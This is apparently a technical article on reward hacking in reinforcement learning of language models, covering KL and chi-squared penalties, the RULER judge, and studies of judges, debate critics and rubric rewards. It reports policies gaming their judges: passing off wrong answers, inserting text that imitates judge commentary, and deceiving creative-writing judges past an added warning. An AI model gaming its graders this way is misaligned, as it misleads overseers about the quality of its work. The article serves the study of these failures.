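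The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes in the same group have equal rewards, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. A person who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that most others are bad too, and a reward model can learn the same, so the requirement may be much lower in practice. The theorem also concerns an agent that finds the best policy for its score, and it does not show how close current agents are to that.

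Limited optimisation can still be worthwhile. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimising even a proxy with very little information can improve on the best uninformed behaviour if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to that behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' law. The result shows only that some suitable proxy and penalty exist, and gives no way to find how far to optimise the proxy a developer has. They regard KL penalties and early stopping as limits on an agent's capabilities, which also limit the good it can do.

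### Penalising unusual situations

A KL penalty usually compares the probabilities of actions. Over many steps, small changes in these probabilities can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulation of diabetes treatment in which a policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Its actions look similar to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range.

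They therefore penalise the policy for reaching situations, or taking actions in them, that were rare under the reference policy. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (how often the trained policy does this / how often the reference policy does) − 1,

where the average is over what the trained policy does. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If a situation becomes 1,000 times as common, it contributes 6.9 to the KL average but 1,000 to the chi-squared average, so the second penalty discourages rare situations much more strongly.

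The chi-squared divergence also blocks the heavy-tailed trick in some cases. With the 1/t³ tail and a threshold of 1,000, the policy with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. This protection requires the scores to have finite variance, so it fails when the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite. Applying the KL penalty to the situations a policy visits would not be enough on its own, since Kwa and colleagues' result also covers that case.

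Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty comes with a guarantee. If *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)),

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy reward by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The developer can calculate this without seeing the true reward, but only if *r* is known.

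Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with various penalties and compared the true rewards, where higher is better. Each result is the median of five runs with the best penalty weight.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
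| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Each penalty prevented most of the damage. The penalty on situations did better in the first four tasks, most clearly in insulin dosing, where the KL penalty on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. In the pandemic simulation, every penalised policy performed far worse than one trained on the true reward, so a penalty can prevent harm without achieving most of the possible benefit.

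For single chat replies, penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent, so the last row compares only chi-squared with KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but did not test any. Penalising situations is also harder, because developers cannot directly calculate how often a policy reaches each situation. They have to train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, then use its output to estimate the ratio of these frequencies.

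Liu and colleagues developed a robust variant in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Instead of trusting one proxy and adding a penalty, they consider every reward function that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the same units as before, this worst case works out as

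r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed gain is 0.20, only slightly better than Laidlaw and colleagues' 0.19. Policies trained this way nevertheless had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the original method, and similar true rewards. Part of the original method's weakness was that its second network had too little training to recognise unfamiliar situations, and the policy still entered some that the reference policy never reached. Training that network more reduced the problem.

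Both methods still require some knowledge of the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that the original experiments used the value of *r* that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not identify in practice. They instead chose *r* by the worst-case reward, and got values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. But the worst case is calculated for an assumed *r*, so the guarantee does not hold if the real correlation is lower.

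Both guarantees also exclude situations that the reference policy never reaches, which matters after a pipeline change. If a support agent gains a tool for issuing refunds, the reference policy's old records contain no refunds, so the developer can't use them to estimate how well the score ranks refunds. The developer would have to run the reference policy with the new tool and estimate the correlation again. When the company in the earlier example added expired policies to its archive, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0, and no penalty weight could have made that score informative.

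### Finding the peak without a gold reward

Researchers could draw these curves because they had a trusted score that training did not use. Gao and colleagues used their large reward model, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts, and Laidlaw and colleagues used the known true reward of each simulation. Aouad and colleagues even used the gold reward to choose the best *n* for each proxy. A developer who trains an agent to write research reports has no such score, so they cannot see where the curve peaks.

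Measurements taken during training are little help in locating the peak in true performance. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, let alone one that could be used to infer the gold reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor a model's accuracy at ranking pairs of replies was a useful guide to the quality of the trained model. Some runs in which a language-model judge supplies the reward have no peak, because true accuracy never rises.

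A developer cannot safely copy a stopping point from a published experiment. The coefficients of Gao and colleagues' curves depend on the proxy, its data and the training method. Their gold reward was itself a model of human preferences, so the curves do not capture any difference between that model and what people wanted. The researchers also warn that the curves may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

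Expert ratings can partly replace the gold reward. A developer can save copies of the policy during training and have experts rate a sample of replies from each. The top of the curve may be broad, as in the example with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, so a rough estimate of the peak is enough, provided the developer notices that quality has stopped rising before it has fallen far.

A stopping point found this way is specific to the pipeline it was found in. Suppose a developer has learned to stop at 7.4 nats, and then a new search tool makes the scoring function less reliable on unfamiliar replies, raising *b* from 0.5 to 1 while *a* stays at 1. The gold reward now peaks at 1 nat. At 7.4 nats, ln d is 1, so the gold reward is d(1 − 1), or zero. A developer who still stopped there would probably see a good score, but training would not have improved the gold reward.

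## Replacing scoring code with a language-model judge

Scoring code often fails when the prompt or search tool changes because it checks only for the traces its author expected. A language-model judge can read the new prompt and whatever the tool returned. Daily Dose of DS therefore claims that RULER, OpenPipe's judge, "solves" the reward problem "for every task". This is true only if the judge's scores remain sensible when the developer changes the pipeline and after a policy has trained on them for hundreds of steps.

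### How RULER scores a group

OpenPipe released RULER (Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards) in July 2025. The policy attempts the same task several times, usually four to eight, and RULER sends all the attempts to a language-model judge in one request. The judge infers the agent's goal from the agent's system prompt and gives each attempt a score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation. GRPO then uses the scores as rewards. Developers can choose any model as the judge and add their own grading instructions.

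OpenPipe gives two reasons for showing the judge a whole group. Comparing several solutions is easier for a model than scoring one in isolation, and GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group, so the judge doesn't need a well-calibrated scale.

Research on translation supports the first reason. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score competing translations of the same text. It ranked 56.2% of pairs correctly when it scored each translation separately and 70.1% when it scored them together. Random scoring would have ranked 40.0% correctly, because ties also count. The difference was largest on texts full of idioms and slang, where the judge had to prefer an expert's translation to a machine's: it was right on 51.3% of pairs when scoring separately and 88.9% when scoring together. Judges that scored translations separately often gave the same top mark to good and bad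 ones, which leaves GRPO no difference in scores to learn from.

OpenPipe tested RULER on four tasks. In the launch post, co-founder Kyle Corbitt reported that small Qwen 2.5 models trained with RULER beat the best prompted frontier model on all four, and beat models trained with hand-written rewards on three, though the documentation says they did so "slightly".

This is encouraging but weak evidence. It comes from the tool's makers, and if the two kinds of reward were equally good, RULER would still have a 31% chance of winning at least three of the four tasks. OpenPipe also needed a way to measure which model was better, so these were presumably tasks where a developer could tell good work from bad. A judge is most needed on tasks where nobody can easily do that.

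### What a judge repairs

Daily Dose of DS used OpenAI's o3 to score replies to the refund question under two system prompts. When the prompt told the agent to use the retrieved context to answer accurately, the reply that invented a store credit and a hotline scored 0.45, because part of it was right. When the prompt told the agent to use only the retrieved context and add nothing else, a similar reply scored 0.20, without anyone editing scoring code.

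The newsletter attributes the drop to the stricter prompt. The judge's explanation supports this, since it mentions the instruction the reply violated. But the second group also contained one more accurate reply, and a judge that scores replies against each other may give a bad one a lower score when the group contains more good ones. The newsletter also reports only one scoring of each group.

If the prompt was the cause, the edit made training discourage the invented reply in the second group twice as strongly. The reply's advantage is −0.82 with its score of 0.20, and would have been −0.41 with a score of 0.45.

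The table applies the same reasoning to the support agent whose hand-written scoring code failed after several pipeline changes. The last column lists the results expected from a competent judge, not measured results.

| Pipeline change | Hand-written code | A judge that reads the prompt and the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Search returns reworded summaries | Penalised an accurate paraphrase | Compares meanings, so the paraphrase should still score well |
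| Prompt asks for the phone line's hours | Penalised replies that complied | Reads the instruction and should reward compliance |
| New tool that looks up orders | Scored a refusal above the right answer | Sees the tool's record, but may treat the right answer as a violation if the prompt still allows only "retrieved context" |
| Search returns expired policies | Rewarded quoting them | Also rewards quoting them, unless the passages show their dates |

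A judge therefore handles changes in wording and format well, but it handles a new tool only if the prompt permits the tool's use. It has no advantage over scoring code when nothing it reads contains evidence of the mistake.

### What the developer has to maintain instead

With RULER, the system prompt specifies the reward. Developers usually write prompts to steer a model, so they leave out whatever the model already does well. For example, a prompt may not tell the agent to avoid transferring customers needlessly, because the agent rarely did so before training. Training can make these transfers more common, and the judge then has no instruction against them.

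Anyone who edits the prompt now also edits the reward. If a colleague adds "always sound confident" to improve the tone, the judge may start to reward confident guesses. A mistake in the prompt, such as an outdated refund period, misleads the agent and the judge in the same way, so the judge will score the wrong answer highly.

Using a language-model judge also makes it harder to tell misspecification from a grading error. The rule the judge applies depends on how that particular model interprets the prompt, so a developer has no separate statement of the rule to apply by hand and compare with the score.

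A developer who upgrades a judge because it scores better on a benchmark may get a reward that is easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared a small open model with a verifier that other researchers had made by training that model further. The verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted one type of answer with no mathematical content on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. When policies were trained on hard problems against each judge, they exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

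RULER puts a whole group of attempts in one request, so the judge's input limit matters. Eight attempts of 30,000 tokens each total 240,000 tokens, not counting any opening messages they share. If the developer shortens the records to fit, they may lose the search result that shows a reply is false. OpenPipe warns that very large groups can confuse the judge, but also suggests larger groups as a remedy for inconsistent rankings.

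For production use, OpenPipe recommends a setting that drops any group the judge fails to score. If long attempts cause most of these scoring failures, the agent stops learning from its longest tasks. Cursor caused a similar distortion by discarding broken tool calls.

The order of the attempts can also affect their scores. When a reader asked whether RULER corrected for this, Corbitt said it did not, but that OpenPipe could judge each group several times in different orders. Suppose four attempts all deserve 0.8, but the judge gives the first one 0.9. The first attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. This error averages out over many groups if the order is random, but if the software lists attempts in the order they finished, short attempts tend to come first and training favours brevity.

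Judges may also prefer text written by models, especially their own, but this is hard to establish because a judge that picks its own answer may be picking the better one, or may be bad at judging the task. Researchers can test for self-preference by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, it does not favour its own answers.

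If the judge favoured all model-written text equally, the preference would cancel out under GRPO, because the same policy writes every attempt in a group. But some attempts resemble the judge's own style more than others, so training would move the policy towards that style, whether or not customers like it. The preference would matter even more if the developer later used the same judge to compare the trained agent with human staff.

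### What relative scores hide

The four refund replies under the stricter prompt scored 0.98, 0.96, 0.20 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.5475 and a standard deviation of about 0.426. The table shows the resulting advantages and those of an invented group in which every reply is bad.

| Group | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two good replies and two bad ones | 0.98, 0.96, 0.20, 0.05 | +1.02, +0.97, −0.82, −1.17 |
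| Four bad replies | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

The least bad reply in the second group scores 0.20, but training reinforces it more than the best reply in the first group. In the first group, training discourages a reply with the same score, the one that invents a store credit. This would matter if part of the pipeline failed, for example if the search tool stopped working and returned nothing. Every reply would then be a guess unless it disclosed the failure, and training would reinforce whichever guess the judge rated most plausible.

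The effect comes partly from dividing by the standard deviation. The version of GRPO in DeepSeek-V3.2 only subtracts the mean, so the best reply in the first group would get 0.43 and the least bad one in the second 0.075. This helps only if the judge gives low and similar scores to a group of bad replies. A judge asked to rank replies against each other may spread their scores over the whole scale, in which case subtracting only the mean no longer helps.

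Developers can add a separate reward to RULER's scores, such as 1 for passing a factual check. This helps when some replies in a group pass and others fail. If all four fail, the check adds zero to each score and the advantages don't change, so training still reinforces the least bad failure. The developer could avoid this only by leaving out the whole group, but then the agent would learn nothing from the tasks it finds hardest.

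Relative scores also make progress hard to see. If all the replies get better or worse together, the judge may still give the best 0.9 and the worst 0.2, leaving the average score unchanged. Yang and colleagues note that scores from group comparisons are not on the same scale from one group to the next. To evaluate their finished translation models, they had a judge score each translation separately alongside a human reference. A developer of a support agent could keep a set of expert replies and periodically have the judge compare new replies with them, provided the judge doesn't favour model-written text.

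### Rising acceptance without rising accuracy

In October 2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured what policies learn when a judge is the only source of reward. The experiment trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems. The judge was given the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The reward was its confidence in "yes". The judge stayed fixed throughout training, which lasted 150 to 250 steps.

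The problems had known answers, so Wang could check the judge's verdicts on 200 problems kept out of training. The table shows six of the twelve pairings of policy and judge, and a control run that used the answer key for the reward.

| Policy (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
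| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 1.5 billion | None (answer key) | | 61% → 65% |

Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy never improved by more than 0.04 in any of the twelve pairings. Unlike Gao and colleagues' policies, which improved before they declined, these policies showed no clear initial improvement that a developer could have kept by stopping early.

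In the control run, training with the answer key raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096) on a larger set of 500 problems. This policy could therefore have improved over the same training steps, but it did not with the judge's reward. The smaller policy gained only 0.022 with the answer key, which could be chance, so its lack of improvement with the judge's reward may have had another cause. But the weakest judges' rewards do seem to have caused its fall to 2% and 9%, since it stayed at about its starting level with the answer key.

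Accuracy on the training attempts was misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 24% to 39%, because the policies became more consistent. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 60% of attempts and gives various wrong answers in the rest. Its most likely answer is already right, so training that raises the 60% to 90% improves accuracy without letting the model solve any problem it couldn't solve before. Wang's main measurements excluded this effect by using each policy's most likely answer.

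Many of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this answer 0.82. A quick reader might miss the error too, and no simple filter would catch such answers.

Judges with more initial skill ended up accepting a smaller share of wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang measured this skill as the probability that a judge would score a random right answer above a random wrong one. Within each model family, the larger judge also did better, but size alone predicted performance poorly across families. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters came to accept between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers that they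 would have rejected at the start.

It is less clear whether a large advantage in ability over the policy protects a judge. A judge with 6.3 times as many parameters as its policy was exploited 3.5 times sooner than one with 4.9 times as many, which suggests that the judge's own ability matters more than its advantage over the policy. Twelve judge-policy pairings are too few to settle this, but the results count against OpenPipe's advice that cheaper judges often work well, at least for long training runs.

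Wang's judges were small, answered without reasoning first and saw one solution at a time. A company using RULER would probably choose a larger model that reasons and compares solutions. But reasoning does not protect completely, as Liu and colleagues showed with judges trained on a gold judge's verdicts. On a fixed set of replies, their reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge only somewhat more than the non-reasoning judges did, but the policies trained on the reasoning judges scored far higher with the gold judge.

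One policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models, partly by deceiving the judges. It had learned to decline requests in a way that the judges rated highly. The researchers had seen similar behaviour in early trials and added a warning to the judges' instructions, but the policy learned to get past it. A reasoning judge also takes a lot of compute, because it generates reasoning about every attempt. The researchers used as many machines to run the judges as to train the policy.

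### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a developer has time to fix only some. Lyu and colleagues tested whether a developer can predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They studied 14 types of answer that contain no mathematics, such as stray symbols, stock opening phrases and bare claims to be correct. Their judges compared each answer with the correct one, which made judging easier than in Wang's setting.

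Their prediction rests on how GRPO works. Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy happens to try it and the judge happens to accept it. The number of rewarded uses per training step is therefore

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate,

where N is the number of attempts per step (256 in their experiment), propensity is how often the starting policy produces that type of answer, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a policy produces one trick in 4% of attempts and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. Its exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.3, or about 3.1. Another trick, which the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy produces in only 0.5% of attempts, has an exposure of about 1.2. An audit of the judge alone would flag the second trick as the worse flaw, but the policy should find the first one sooner.

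The starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Lyu and colleagues therefore added examples of them to a short round of preliminary training, varying the proportion between runs. They then trained policies against seven judges in 36 main runs.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of these runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone would have identified that flaw in 6 runs, and propensity alone in 2. The researchers recorded predictions before four further runs in which they blocked one trick by rule, and exposure gave the correct prediction in three. In six runs with only two planted tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, exposure was correct every time.

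All of the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. In a group where the judge accepts a share *q* of the attempts, each accepted attempt scores 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is *q* and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so

advantage of an accepted attempt = (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q).

An accepted attempt carries more weight in training when the judge accepts few others in its group. On hard problems, most honest attempts fail, so a trick that the judge accepts may be the only success in its group. Early in training, the judges with serious flaws accepted about 21% of attempts on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, so an accepted trick carried about 2.6 times as much weight on the hard problems.

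The average effect of a trick also depends on how well honest attempts do. If the judge accepts the trick with probability *f* and ordinary attempts with probability *q*, the trick's average advantage is roughly

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

With *f* at 60%, this is about +0.96 when *q* is 21% and −0.08 when *q* is 64%. Exploiting the same flaw in the same judge therefore helps the policy on hard problems and hurts it slightly on easy ones. By this reasoning, a pipeline change that makes a task harder, such as a new tool that the agent can't yet use well, could make a previously harmless flaw worth exploiting.

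Exposure predicts only which trick spreads first. In several runs, the policy later switched to a trick that the judge accepted more often. Once most responses in a group use the same trick, it earns little advantage, and only a behaviour with a higher acceptance rate can still spread. Blocking the first trick delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps in the two runs where the researchers tried it.

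Developers could use the method before training by sampling a few thousand replies from the starting policy and testing the judge on suspicious types of reply. They would have to repeat it after changing the system prompt, since a new prompt can change what the policy tends to write. But the method covers only flaws that somebody has listed. A developer couldn't have listed the fluent wrong sums in Wang's experiment as a separate type, because they look like ordinary work. The evidence also comes from one small policy in which the researchers had planted the tricks.

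### Adding a critic

A developer can give the judge help instead of improving it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this by training a model to debate. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model supplies the reward.

One copy of the policy solves a competition mathematics problem, and another copy, the critic, argues against the solution. A weaker judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right, without seeing the correct answer. The solver's reward is the share of eight sampled verdicts that favour it, and the critic gets the remainder, so six favourable verdicts give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updates the policy in both roles while the judge stays fixed. The idea is that as the policy gets better at making wrong answers look right, it also gets better at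 exposing them.

Without a critic, the judge's reward rose while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert text that imitated the judge's commentary. This text appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as well correlated with the truth as at the start, and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 0.747, compared with 0.726 without a critic and 0.773 when the researchers used the true answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers. The gain of about two percentage points is modest. Staying near the peak is more valuable to a developer with no answer key, who can't tell when to stop training.

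Critics can exploit judges too. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers limited each objection to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless something restricts them.

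The critic's prompt also mattered less than its reward. One critic was told to be honest and confirm correct solutions, and another to make the strongest case against every solution. Both ended up rarely conceding and often quibbling over the wording of the problem. RULER relies on the judge to enforce the agent's prompt, so training can likewise override an instruction if the judge doesn't notice violations.

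When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning, the critic began to invent quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level of debates with the stronger judge. Critics that did not train alongside the solver gave no clear benefit, so adding a fixed second model isn't enough. Debate also needs more training steps, because only half of each batch trains the solver and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter.

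One of their unsuccessful alternatives is directly relevant to RULER because it asked the judge which of two solutions was better. The policy exploited this judge faster than the one that scored solutions singly, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Yang and colleagues found that comparison makes judges more accurate on existing translations. The two results are compatible, because comparison can make a judge more accurate on typical answers and still give a policy trained against it more ways to exploit it. RULER compares up to eight attempts and shows the judge the whole system prompt, so it may behave differently from the judges in either study. None of these studies tested RULER under long training against a known true reward.

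### From mathematics to agents

Wang, Lyu and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues all used mathematics because they needed an answer key to detect exploitation. Their policies wrote solutions without using tools. Liu and colleagues trained on general requests, such as creative writing, but their only gold judge was another model, and the policy fooled that too.

An agent's work could be harder to judge than a mathematical solution. A false step in a calculation is false regardless of the rest of the solution, but the quality of a research report depends partly on balance and emphasis. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise persuasive but unsound arguments on tasks like the report. An agent's trajectory is also far longer than a solution to an arithmetic problem, and it contains text from websites and documents that neither the developer nor the policy wrote.

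Agent tasks could be easier to judge in other respects. A judge reading a support conversation can check a reply against the retrieved passage, whereas Wang's judges had to work out the sum themselves. A critic could point to the exact line of the passage that contradicts an invented hotline number, which is simpler than explaining an error in a proof. This advantage depends on the passage being current and complete.

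The experiments also kept the pipeline fixed, so they show what happens as a policy trains against a judge, but not whether a judge that still works after a prompt or tool changes is as hard to exploit as before. A researcher could test this directly on tasks like the airline bookings in *τ-bench* by training an agent only on a judge's scores, changing the tools halfway through the run, and using the database comparison as a gold reward kept out of training.

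## Rubrics and partial checks

A rubric gives developers a separate rule to check a judge's scores against, which they lack when the judge works only from the agent's prompt. A person can apply the rubric's criteria by hand and find out whether a wrong score comes from the criteria or from how the judge applied them.

### From criteria to a reward

Each prompt usually has its own rubric. Every criterion has a weight *w*, which is positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge gives a mark *g* of 1 if the criterion is true of the reply and 0 if it is not. Mahmoud and colleagues combine the marks as follows:

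reward = (Σ w g for positive weights + Σ |w| (1 − g) for negative weights) / Σ |w|.

The result always lies between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to two replies to the refund question, using a hypothetical rubric. Reply A leaves out how to start a claim. Reply B explains it but also invents a store credit.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the 30-day limit | +5 | 1 | 1 |
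| Says that downloaded products are not refundable | +3 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how to start a claim | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes a claim that the passage does not support | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| *Reward* | | 13/15 = 0.87 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides Σ w g by the sum of the positive weights, which gives 0.8 and 0.5. For any one rubric, the two formulas differ only by an added constant and a scale factor, so GRPO produces the same advantages from both if it divides by the standard deviation.

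If the developer had not thought of the last criterion, A would score 0.8 and B 1.0 because the rubric would be misspecified. If the rubric included the criterion but the judge overlooked the store credit, A would score 0.87 and B 1.0 because of a grading error. Training would reinforce inventing the credit in both cases, but a better judge would prevent only the grading error.

### Gains over a single rating

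In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions and compared rubric rewards with rewards from judges that give one overall rating. Models trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote rubrics, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 42.8% would count as 7%. The GPQA-Diamond result is better evidence of real improvement because that test has an answer key. A policy trained on rubrics may do well on HealthBench partly because it has learned to satisfy rubrics. Rubrics also made the results depend less on the size of the judge.

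Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with human-written rubrics and got better results on every benchmark they used than with a single rating. Rubrics written by a language model did worse than human-written ones on seven of nine measures.

### Marking errors that grow during training

Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether such gains hold up when better judges apply the same rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the policy's replies with the same rubrics but was not used in training. On replies from the untrained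 model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

Their main measure looks only at what the policy has just learned. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits.

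If the policy gains new credits worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 9 points of them, the rate is 45%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the panel judged the replies had not met. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so using a larger policy did not prevent the problem. HealthBench scores were consistent with the panel's judgments. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

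Many of these are clear grading errors. The judge was instructed to credit a criterion only if the reply met every part of it. But in 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the reply had met only some parts of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the reply had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, in nearly the same proportions. Developers could probably prevent some of these errors by splitting compound criteria into single ones, as Rezaei and colleagues required of their annotators, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

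The panel can also be wrong. When human experts marked about 3,200 medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B matched them about as well as the panel members did (80.2 against 79.7 to 80.9, on a scale up to 100), and GPT-4o-mini did worse (76.3). The panel may therefore have wrongly rejected some of the credits in the runs with GPT-OSS-120B. Panel mistakes are less likely to explain the rise from 39% to 65%, because the HealthBench scores fell in the same run.

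### What the rubric leaves out

A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

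| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The frontier judges also preferred the trained model when they applied the rubric, so poor marking cannot explain the disagreement. If the developer wanted the qualities in the table, the rubric was misspecified. About 90% of its weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% depended on the absence of errors or unwanted content.

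During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest increase in safety disclaimers, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Replies that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but about the same proportion of their claims were false. Errors seem to have accumulated mainly because the replies made more claims. The rubrics gave credit for each required fact and deducted little for the material added to it.

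More accurate marking still reduced the decline in overall ratings. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. The rubric cannot account for all of the remaining declines, because GPT-OSS-120B also made some marking errors.

The comparison without a rubric favoured shorter replies, however. Its instructions told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate reply. The judges also rated conciseness before giving their overall score. No human experts compared whole replies, and each configuration had only one training run. The lower rating for factual correctness is therefore more worrying than the size of the overall decline.

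### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Three frontier judges are expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten replies to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its system prompt. The researchers then compute how probable the same policy finds these replies with and without the rubric:

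gap = average per token of ln p(reply | prompt) − ln p(reply | prompt and rubric).

Suppose a typical token in these replies has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap narrows to −0.11. A gap near zero means the policy writes nearly the same replies whether or not it sees the rubric.

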